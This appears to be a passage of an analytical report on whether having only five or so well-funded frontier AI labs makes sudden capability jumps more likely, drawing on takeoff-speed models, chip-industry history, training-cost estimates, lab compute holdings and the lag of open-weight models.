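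Christiano's remark about secrecy drying up has held up poorly for methods. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, and labs now keep some finished models unreleased. Hidden models matter more than hidden methods, because once a model is released, customers can test it and rivals can see what is possible even if they don't know how it was made. The best evidence for Christiano would be short gaps between finishing and releasing models, together with forecasts from public scores that regularly come close to the next release. Evidence against him would be a lab using a much better model in its own research for many months before anyone outside could test it. One long delay for safety reasons wouldn't count for much if rivals had meanwhile released models about as good.

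### Five labs and their large bets

These arguments are stronger together than separately. A lab can run hundreds of small experiments a year, but it can make only a few large bets, such as a full-size training run on an unfamiliar design. Suppose there are 20 plausible directions for large bets, and each lab picks two of them at random each year. The share of directions that nobody tries in a given year, with *n* labs, is

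$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{20}\right)^n$$

With five labs, the chance that no lab tries a given direction is 59%, so about 12 of the 20 directions go untried. With fifty labs, the chance is about half of one percent, and in most years at least one lab would try each direction. Even if the five labs never duplicated each other, they could cover only ten directions.

If every lab misses a research direction this year, one of them can still try it next year. At these odds, each direction has a 41% chance of being tried in any given year, so the average wait is about two and a half years, compared with about one year if there were fifty labs. That difference isn't huge, but it matters most if better chips and larger budgets make the neglected idea more valuable during the wait. The first lab to try it would then get several years of gains at once.

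Labs try what looks most promising, so most of the directions they ignore are probably bad. An idea that shows some sign of working in a small experiment will usually attract somebody, and five labs can run many small experiments. The case for a dangerous gap therefore requires an idea that looks poor at small scale but works well at large scale. The case is stronger if the people who believe in the idea can't easily explain why. A researcher may have good reasons for optimism, built up over years of specialised work, that she can't quickly pass on to an investor. If there are five well-funded labs rather than fifty, she soon runs out of managements to ask for money, and if one says yes, it has no reason to tell the others.

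How likely a sudden jump is depends on how much frontier progress comes from large bets. If new ideas are as modest as Christiano judged them in 2021, five labs making hundreds of small changes each would still produce fairly steady progress, because luck averages out. But if each lab also made two large bets a year, there would be ten in total, and a single success could add more than all the small changes combined.

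## The case that the number of labs matters little

The number of large discoveries left to make in AI depends on the technology, and labs can't change it. If the biggest is worth a month of progress, even a lab with no rivals would struggle to make a jump. If it is worth five years and can't be made in smaller steps, fifty labs could do little to prevent a jump, because one of them would find it first. People who reason this way study the technology before they consider the number of labs. Their view isn't necessarily comforting. Yudkowsky compares AI with a nuclear reactor, and that comparison is just as alarming if there are many labs.

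### Effort and lumpiness

A reader who commented on the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky suggested describing any field by the total effort people put into making discoveries and by its lumpiness, or how much of its progress comes from a few large discoveries rather than many small ones. At a given level of lumpiness, more effort makes progress smoother, so the reader expected AI to advance more continuously in a world of a trillion people. But investors could spend tens of trillions of dollars on AI and still see jumps if the available discoveries were lumpy enough. The reader thought only evidence could settle whether effort or lumpiness matters more for AI.

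The number of labs does not by itself determine the total research effort. Fifty labs with 100 researchers each put in the same effort as five labs with 1,000 each, unless the fifty duplicate less of one another's work or explore a wider range of ideas.

A simple model shows why lumpiness could matter more than effort. Suppose the chance that a discovery is at least *x* times some minimum size is $x^{-a}$. If *a* is 3, one discovery in a thousand is ten times the minimum. If *a* is 1.1, about one in thirteen is. In a year with *N* discoveries, the share of progress that comes from the single biggest one shrinks roughly in proportion to

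$$N^{\frac{1}{a}-1}$$

If researchers put in 100 times the effort and make 100 times as many discoveries, the biggest discovery's share of progress falls to about a twentieth of what it was when *a* is 3, but only to about two-thirds when *a* is 1.1. That share is a rough measure of the possible jump, because a discovery that supplies half a year's progress can put a lab six months ahead if no other lab releases it. Extra effort therefore makes jumps much smaller in fields where large discoveries are already rare, but helps very little in fields where they are more common, which is where people would most want it to help.

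Nobody has measured *a* for AI. Christiano's guess that big jumps make up about 10% of progress in algorithms suggests a fairly high value. The reader also thought practical work makes progress smoother than a list of ideas would suggest. Even a team with a unique insight has many fiddly details to work out, so its progress is the sum of many small successes and failures.

### Which way the causation runs

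The critic who had asked how broadly to define a field also made a more radical objection. More people would clearly make AI progress faster, but the critic questioned whether they would make it more continuous, and suggested that cause and effect run the other way. A field with many small, valuable improvements attracts many workers, because people without exceptional talent can contribute and the work pays, while a field with a few large improvements has room for only a few people. On this view, the large number of AI researchers today is evidence that progress now comes in small pieces, but it is little evidence about whether a large discovery lies ahead.

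If having many labs makes progress smooth, a fall from fifty labs to five is worrying. But if the labs entered because small improvements were available, the effect of the fall depends on why the others left. A rise in the price of training drives labs out without changing what remains to be discovered, so the five that can still pay should find the same small improvements as before. If labs leave because the cheap improvements have run out, the remaining improvements may be larger as well as more expensive. Rising prices clearly explain much of the exit from AI, though the two causes are hard for outsiders to separate.

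AI Impacts found that jumps were rarer in measures close to a technology's main purpose, but this doesn't settle whether competition prevents jumps. Such measures may rise more smoothly because they combine many parts of a process. The amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day depends on the machine, its power source and the worker's skill, so it would probably rise fairly smoothly even if few people were trying to improve it.

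Computer Go is harder to explain by reversed causation alone. The rules of the game did not change when DeepMind arrived, but DeepMind's much larger effort still produced a jump.

### Progress that follows computing power

The most detailed model in which the number of labs hardly matters comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, ranks AI systems on a single scale, the "effective compute" that went into training them. This is the amount of computing power, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result from a tenth of the computing power, each unit of computing power counts ten times as much. For the largest training run at any time,

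$$C = S \times H \times D$$

where *C* is effective compute, *S* the quality of the software, *H* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *D* the dollars spent on computing power for that run. The growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of *C*. Davidson assumes that capability rises continuously with *C*, so a lab that increases its effective compute steadily will also improve its models steadily. The equation has no term for the number of labs.

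He uses the model to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The size of this compute gap depends on the technology, and it plays much the same role in his model as lumpiness does in the two-quantity picture. If the gap is small, AI will move from the first level to the second very quickly, whoever builds it.

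The evidence on the size of the gap is weak and inconsistent. Differences in human brain size suggest that making a brain ten times as large would add about 120 IQ points, which Davidson considers enough to cross the gap. That extrapolation, which he calls heroic, implies a gap of only 10 to 100 times in training compute, while his comparison of language models of different sizes suggests about 100,000 times.

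He expects human investment alone to increase the effective compute of the largest run about fivefold a year at first, then about two and a half times a year once the run can't keep taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. With his best-guess numbers, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with the work and about five if it does. Across many simulations with varied assumptions, the median is about three years, and one simulation in ten takes less than ten months. Nearly all of this speed-up happens without jumps. Astral Codex Ten's review of the model compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep.

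Davidson's model assumes smooth progress, so its simulations aren't evidence for it. The model leaves out new paradigms, meaning fundamentally different ways of building AI. These are what worry Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's report mostly assumes their concerns away. Davidson does allow for some of them. After adjusting the results by eye for what the model omits, including some kinds of discontinuous progress and delays in deploying AI, he put a 10% chance on a takeoff of about four months or less. In the simulations, the same chance corresponded to about ten months or less.

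His model does allow one way for the number of labs to matter, because the spending term *D* depends partly on what share of the world's AI chips goes into the largest run. If five equally large labs merged and pooled the chips from their separate runs into one, that run would be five times as large as any of them could have managed alone. That is about one year of progress at the faster pace and about a year and nine months at the slower one. By this reckoning, going from five labs to one would cause a noticeable but fairly modest one-off jump. Going from fifty labs to five could have caused a larger jump if it had happened overnight, but it took years.

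### Chipmaking, from two dozen firms to three

Chipmaking is a good test of this view because most competitors dropped out as costs rose, while the product stayed easy to measure. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon, and each new generation of their methods packs more transistors (tiny electronic switches) into the same area. They name the generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, although the names stopped matching any real dimension long ago.

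About two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, when the 130-nanometre generation entered production around 2001. Roughly half a dozen could by the 28-nanometre generation, around 2011, and four by the 14-nanometre generation a few years later. GlobalFoundries, one of those four, gave up on the 7-nanometre generation in 2018 because it could not justify the cost, leaving Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The Chinese firm SMIC has since made chips of about that generation with older machines. Counts for the earlier generations differ by a few companies, depending on who qualifies, but everyone agrees that the number fell.

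Transistor density didn't jump as the others left. According to figures Intel published in 2017, its chips went from 3.3 million transistors per square millimetre in 2007 to 37.5 million in 2014. That is three and a half doublings in seven years, or one every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law.

Intel then tried a bigger step, to about 101 million transistors per square millimetre. At the old rate that step was worth almost three years of progress, but Intel did not reach volume production until 2019, about five years later. With density measured in doublings, the formula for the size of a jump gives

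$$J = 2 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{100.8}{37.5}\right) - 5 \approx -2 \text{ years}$$

so Intel finished about two years behind trend. Its managers later admitted that they had attempted too much at once. TSMC overtook it in 2018 with a density of roughly 91 million by most estimates, which also put the record more than a year behind the old trend.

Progress has slowed since. Based on Apple's transistor counts and analysts' measurements of chip size, the phone processors TSMC makes for Apple had about 83 million transistors per square millimetre in 2018 and about 183 million in 2023, doubling roughly every four years. These figures understate the improvement in logic circuits, because part of each processor is memory, which has almost stopped shrinking. Even so, there is no sign in them that having fewer competitors produced larger steps.

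Total research effort on chips rose while the number of firms fell from two dozen to three. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase could have kept progress smooth despite the loss of firms. Growth in density did slow as transistors approached the physical limits of silicon, but that would probably have happened with twenty firms too.

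Three rich rivals remain, so the chip record fits equally well with the view that a few rivals are enough and the view that their number matters little. To tell which view is right, we need a firm that was well ahead on its own, and Intel is the closest example. In 2012 it began selling chips with a new, fin-shaped transistor, and TSMC and Samsung took about three more years to do the same. While it was ahead, Intel kept to its two-year cycle, though it could have saved up several improvements and released them together. It lost the lead when it attempted a larger step. This is only one company over about seven years, but it suggests that progress can stay smooth without close rivals because large steps are difficult.

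### What a single developer could still do

Chipmakers also coordinated more than AI labs do. From the early 1990s until 2016, the American industry, and later an international group, published roadmaps of what dimensions chips should reach, and when, over roughly the next fifteen years. Suppliers of machines and chemicals planned around those dates. The steady doubling therefore happened partly because competitors had agreed to keep to a timetable. AI labs share some suppliers but have no public timetable of this kind.

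The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, but chipmakers could follow its progress for years before they depended on it. ASML delivered test machines to research centres more than a decade before chipmakers used this printing method in mass production in 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC also bought shares in the company in 2012 to speed up its research. An AI lab that invents a better training method has no comparable reason to show it to its rivals.

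A lone AI lab would also decide when to use its computing power. Davidson assumes that once investors understand AI's potential, the largest training run's share of the world's chips roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit. He expects developers to behave this way, but the technology doesn't require it. In 2023 he estimated that the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that by 2030 it could still grow by a factor of 10 to 100. Developers could increase the share gradually or in a few large steps, like the one OpenAI took when it trained GPT-3 with about 300 times the computing power of GPT-2.

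Suppose a lab usually puts a tenth of its R&D compute (all the computing power it uses to develop models) into its largest run, and the rest into experiments and smaller models. Without buying more chips, it could put half into the next run, making that run five times as large. If it also trained for twice as long, the run would be ten times as large. That equals about 17 months of progress at Davidson's faster pace, and about two and a half years at the slower one. So a smooth supply of chips doesn't guarantee smooth progress, because a lab can keep most of its compute out of its largest runs and then put much of it into one.

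This has practical limits. A lab that takes chips away from experiments learns less about how to train the large model, and some faults show up only at full scale. Waiting also costs money. Intel had a strong reason not to wait even when well ahead, because it earned money by selling new chips to people who already owned old ones, and it had expensive factories to keep busy. An AI company that depends on customers is in a similar position. A government project, or a lab that gains more from using its best model in its own research than from selling it, could wait much longer.

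## How many organisations can pay for frontier training

How safely a lab could wait like that depends partly on how many others can pay to overtake it. The usual guess is five to ten, but the right number depends on whether they must pay only for a single training run or also for the research needed to choose that run, which costs far more.

### The price of one run

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and the chips behind them. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training runs of 45 models that each ranked among the ten largest of their time. Each estimate includes electricity and the wear on the chips during the run, since a lab can reuse the chips afterwards. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2 to 3.1. Using cloud rental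 prices instead roughly doubled the individual estimates but gave nearly the same growth rate. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Training frontier models has become much more expensive. Fortune (2024) reported an outside estimate of $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2023 that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025.

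Published estimates for 2026 are still well below that. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's training programmes and $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. A scenario study, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), has costs rising from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. The labs don't publish what their runs cost, so the true figures could easily be a few times higher or lower.

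Hundreds of companies could pay a $1.5 billion bill, and so could the government of any rich country. If that were the whole cost, an estimate of five to ten organisations would be far too low.

### The price of knowing what to train

Before the final run, a lab experiments at smaller scale, generates artificial training data, tries ideas that mostly fail, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs of released models.

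MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the number of arithmetic operations it took:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

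Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves, which they took to be 15 to 35% for the main stage of training. Suppose a run needs $10^{25}$ operations on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, it takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

On this method, final runs made up 12.3% of Z.ai's R&D compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model the share falls to about 12%, a slight underestimate because the total still includes the research behind it. The sample is only three companies. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending. Still, OpenAI's budget was about 35 times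 MiniMax's, and both companies spent most of their budgets on things other than final runs.

R&D compute is therefore the better measure of who is competing. In 2024, a company with $500 million could have paid for all of OpenAI's final training runs, but it wouldn't have known which runs to do. OpenAI spent about nine times as much finding that out. Labs find most of their improvements through experiments, so a company that can pay only for a final run is barely taking part in the search for improvements.

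Followers might be able to skip some of this work. They can read papers, hear rumours, study the leaders' models or train on those models' answers. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If copying saved a lot of experimenting, followers would put a larger share of their budgets into final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to, but Z.ai doesn't. Judging by these two, a follower's R&D compute costs four to eight times as much as its final runs.

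Labs also have to pay their research staff. Cottier and colleagues found that these staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, when company shares are counted as pay.

R&D budgets have grown quickly since 2024. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates from the prospectus that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. In the first half of 2025 the figure was $1.2 billion. The 2026 rate is about $12 billion a year, though some of that pays for ordinary office work.

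OpenAI probably spends more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, and has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the split has held, its R&D compute costs about $25 billion this year. If a tenth of that goes to final training runs, they cost about $2.5 billion in total, which is compatible with the largest one costing $1.5 billion.

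### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI compares the labs in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match all of a lab's chips combined. The table also lists each lab's known spending, mostly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The latest estimates for all five labs are for December 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Known spending on compute |
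|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | $6.8 billion in 2024, $16.3 billion in 2025, about $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google doesn't publish it |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | $2.5 billion in 2024, $6.8 billion in 2025, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta doesn't publish it |
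| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | No yearly figure |

The OpenAI estimate is one of the firmer ones because the company has disclosed how much electric power its data centres draw, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, by about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt.

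The cost of frontier AI computing is harder to estimate for Google and Meta because they also use their chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, and guesses that each company's frontier lab used roughly half of the company's chips. Google DeepMind had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI, so it would have paid about as much if it had rented everything at the same prices. Google's actual cost is probably lower because it designs many of its own chips.

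These companies can draw on profits from search and advertising, but even they are near their limits. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud and internet companies would put nearly $700 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, total capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course, in the third quarter of 2026, to overtake the cash their businesses bring in.

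Among the labs whose spending is known, Anthropic's has grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. It is increasing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

The two companies' spending and power figures don't quite match. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, yet by December Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data-centre power. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips from Amazon and Google. The power figure also comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, who might have liked to hear that a rival was spending heavily.

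### The Chinese developers

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Epoch AI searched the job advertisements of these six for clues about their research. They can build good models, and four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

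Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. By August 2026 the two American companies were bringing in $105 billion a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). A tenth of that is about $10 billion, which is less than Anthropic alone was spending on R&D compute in the first half of the year. Even if all six Chinese firms pooled all their AI revenue for research, they couldn't quite match that spending.

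AI revenue understates how much the largest Chinese developers could spend on training. Alibaba has an enormous online shopping business, and ByteDance owns TikTok. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Both companies are probably limited more by chips than by money, because the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022.

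That limit may be loosening. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, claimed to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors. If the claim is true, several other rich Chinese internet companies could presumably do the same.

### Three rings

This section groups AI organisations by whether they train their own large models from scratch and, if they do, whether they have at least a third of the computing power of the best-equipped lab.

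The cut-off of a third is a judgement about which rivals could match the biggest lab's largest run and still do other research. If the biggest lab puts a tenth of its R&D compute into that run, a rival with a third as much compute can match it by using 30% of its own, while a rival with a tenth as much would have to stop all its other research.

| Ring | Rule | Entry price in late 2026 | Who is in it |
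|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, who can push the frontier | Train their own large models, with at least a third of the top lab's computing power | About $8 billion a year of R&D compute | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Followers, who can match the leaders within months | Train their own large models, with less than a third of the top lab's computing power | Probably a few hundred million dollars a year of R&D compute | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, perhaps Meituan |
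| Adapters | Start from a model that someone else trained | From thousands of dollars to a few million | Character.AI, 01.AI and most other companies that build AI products |

The leaders' price is a third of OpenAI's estimated $25 billion. The followers' price is what MiniMax and Z.ai paid, plus an allowance for growth since then. SpaceXAI only just qualifies as a leader, with 35% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. "Within months" is also a generalisation from cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leaders. The lag may differ for other skills.

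The online essay *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* listed the same five leaders. In its forecast, only Google and OpenAI were sure to have enough computing power in 2026, while the others would plausibly have enough. The forecast was too cautious about Anthropic.

Other organisations could join the leaders if they chose to. Microsoft and Amazon own vast numbers of chips, though Epoch AI says it knows little about how many of them the companies use for their own models. Counting the leaders, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance, nine organisations have enough money, so five to ten is about right for the number that could pay.

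Fewer organisations are setting records than can pay for frontier training. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and another OpenAI model at 162. In May, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding but still a contender, and that Meta was spending heavily to catch up. On that evidence, two or three organisations are advancing the frontier and another two or three are spending to reach it.

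Other ways of counting give quite different answers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, measures the concentration of model releases on a scale where 10,000 means one developer releases everything. The score for 2025 was about 490, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. Its sample contains 164 "frontier" models from that year, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. But a count of releases gives a modest model from a small company the same weight as the year's largest training run.

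Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted only models trained with more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest run. In a typical year since 2010 there were three. The number has risen slowly and would reach 11 a year by 2030 if the trend continued, but the trend is weak and Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56. One lab can release several of these models, so the number of labs may be lower. The count also leaves out models whose computing power nobody can estimate, so the true number of models is probably a bit higher.

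### How rising costs push firms out

Suppose a leader's R&D compute costs $8 billion a year and the price triples annually, which is how fast OpenAI's total compute budget is growing in 2026. Three firms can afford $12 billion, $24 billion and $48 billion, and their funds double every year. A firm that starts with *F* billion dollars can keep paying for *t* years as long as

$$F \times 2^t \geq 8 \times 3^t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \leq \frac{\ln(F/8)}{\ln(1.5)}$$

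The firm that starts with $12 billion can keep up for one year, the firm with $24 billion for 2.7 years, and the firm with $48 billion for 4.4 years. All three fall behind even though they get much richer every year. Doubling a firm's starting money lets it keep up for only 1.7 more years.

In this calculation, the richest firm drops out when frontier training costs about a trillion dollars a year, roughly what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres. Costs would start growing more slowly before then, so the calculation is a guide to the next two or three years at most.

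Smaller firms also have to compete for a limited supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than the leaders' demand. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power, expand a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% of it within five years. Growth is unlikely to be that regular, but chips are already getting scarcer, and the price of renting them rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic itself blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

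### What lets firms stay or enter

According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer could spend less than $10 million in 2026 to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. This fall in price helps followers and adapters far more than leaders, because the frontier keeps moving. A country or company with modest funds can nearly always build last year's model. The number of followers may therefore grow while the number of leaders shrinks. Whether followers help to smooth progress depends on how much they discover for themselves.

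New capital can keep a lab among the leaders. The calculation assumed that a firm's funds grow more slowly than the price of frontier training, but Anthropic's have grown faster. In 2023 it spent several times less on compute than Z.ai and MiniMax would need to spend to join the leaders today, but its compute spending then grew about 90-fold in under three years.

Anthropic couldn't have paid for that from its own earnings at first. In December 2025, according to Epoch AI, it projected a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors covered the loss and then lent much larger sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion.

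About $35 billion of this is for chips. Investors lend to a separate company, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders covered by this promise accept 5.75% interest on most of their money, while those without it get 8.5%. Google has made a similar promise to the lenders financing the data centres.

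Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to hold back the leading labs in the near term, but it bases this on one company whose revenue was about to soar. That case is weaker evidence about newcomers, because Broadcom and Google were backing a customer they already knew. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion when *Musings* appeared. The essay put the cost of a 2026 frontier training system at $35 billion to $45 billion, and Epoch later estimated $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. A lab can rent instead of building, but only if someone is willing to build for it.

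Borrowing also makes a leader's position fragile. Nolan reported that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, against $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that Anthropic will need hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue a year to recoup its compute spending. If growth stalled, the amount of computing power it had bought could get one of the two strongest labs into trouble.

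### Who has come and gone

Several well-funded start-ups gave up frontier training in 2024 and early 2025. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection's new chief executive later said the company was no longer trying to compete on the next generation of models. The $1.3 billion was about a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

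Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, stopped training its own large models after Google hired its founders in August 2024. Its interim chief executive said frontier training had become too expensive even for a very large start-up. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and the Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025. Character.AI and 01.AI now build on other developers' models. Most of the researchers carried on at richer companies, so the main effect was fewer separate projects rather than fewer researchers.

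Anyone with enough money could still enter the field in the same years. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 its two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Meta, already a large developer, reorganised its AI work in 2025 and offered researchers very large pay packages to catch up. S&P Global (2026) observes that being first has been a fragile advantage in this industry, and that easy access to capital has helped some companies and burdened others.

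A newcomer that builds its own data centre gives others some warning. The *Musings* essay estimated that a one-gigawatt site takes at least nine months to build and another two or three to fill with chips, and such sites are hard to hide. Renting is much faster. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, so computing power moved from one leading lab to another without new construction.

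Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which the two companies expect in December 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing the prospectus, reports that from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. In about three months, SpaceXAI could therefore return to frontier training with far more computing power, and Anthropic could lose the same chips.

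## What open-weight developers and universities add

Many more organisations look for improvements in AI than can pay for frontier training. Chinese developers with a fraction of the leaders' budgets release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and thousands of university researchers publish their methods. If these groups find gains before the leaders do, the frontier may advance in smaller steps than one would expect from five labs alone. If they mostly copy, they can shorten a leader's advantage, but only after that leader has jumped ahead.

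### The measured lag

Epoch AI measures the catch-up lag on its Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model available and find the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculate the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They treat an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

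The lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. The 5% rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the 2026 lag grew to six months. The gap in points fits the stricter figure better. The best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average, which is nearly seven months of progress if OpenAI's scores rise by about 14 points a year, as the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

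Followers are further behind at breaking into computer systems. The lag of six to seven months mentioned earlier comes from a version of the index built from cyber tests. The best open-weight model on that version in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in its own tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also had models attack simulated networks from start to finish. In a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released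 nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this second result because it has only a few such networks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### Why the figures differ

The two estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it on the day each model's parameters became public. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was level with a Claude model that was 64 days old. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the days between releases, which would make its figure higher than Raschka's if both used the same tests and the same rule for a match.

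The choice of test has a larger effect on the measured gap between open and closed models. By Raschka's count, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, the same model had only just matched GPT-4, which was more than a year old. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Coding and agentic tasks, where Moonshot's models are strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 did much worse on hard mathematics.

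The measured lag also depends on which models count as followers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag for open-weight models over roughly the same years is shorter, probably in part because that group includes Meta's models.

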